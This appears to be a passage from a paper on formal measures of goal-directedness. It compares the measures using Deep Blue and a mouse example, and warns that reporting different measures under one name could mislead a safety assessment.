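Formal measures of goal-directedness can give different results for the same system and all be correct, because they answer different questions. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, but its optimization power in a game won against a grandmaster would be high if the baseline were random legal moves. The finished program would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' usual standard, because it would not adapt if the rules of chess changed. Kosoy's unbounded measure would give it a g near zero for winning at chess, since a short program could play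 perfectly with unlimited time.

Everitt and colleagues object that many earlier measures fail to separate goal-directedness from capability. This is a fair criticism of using those measures to find out how hard a system is trying. It is less relevant to using them to find out how well a goal predicts what the system will do, because a lack of capability also affects its behaviour.

Confusing the two questions could produce a misleading safety record. The mouse in the earlier example always follows its nose, which is right four times in five. If the observer leaves the nose out of the model, the mouse has a MEG of 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, but it scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure. If a laboratory switched from MEG to Everitt and colleagues' measure to save computing time, the score would rise from about a quarter of the scale to the top, although the mouse had not changed. If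 the laboratory reported both numbers as "goal-directedness", an outsider would conclude that the mouse had become far more goal-directed.
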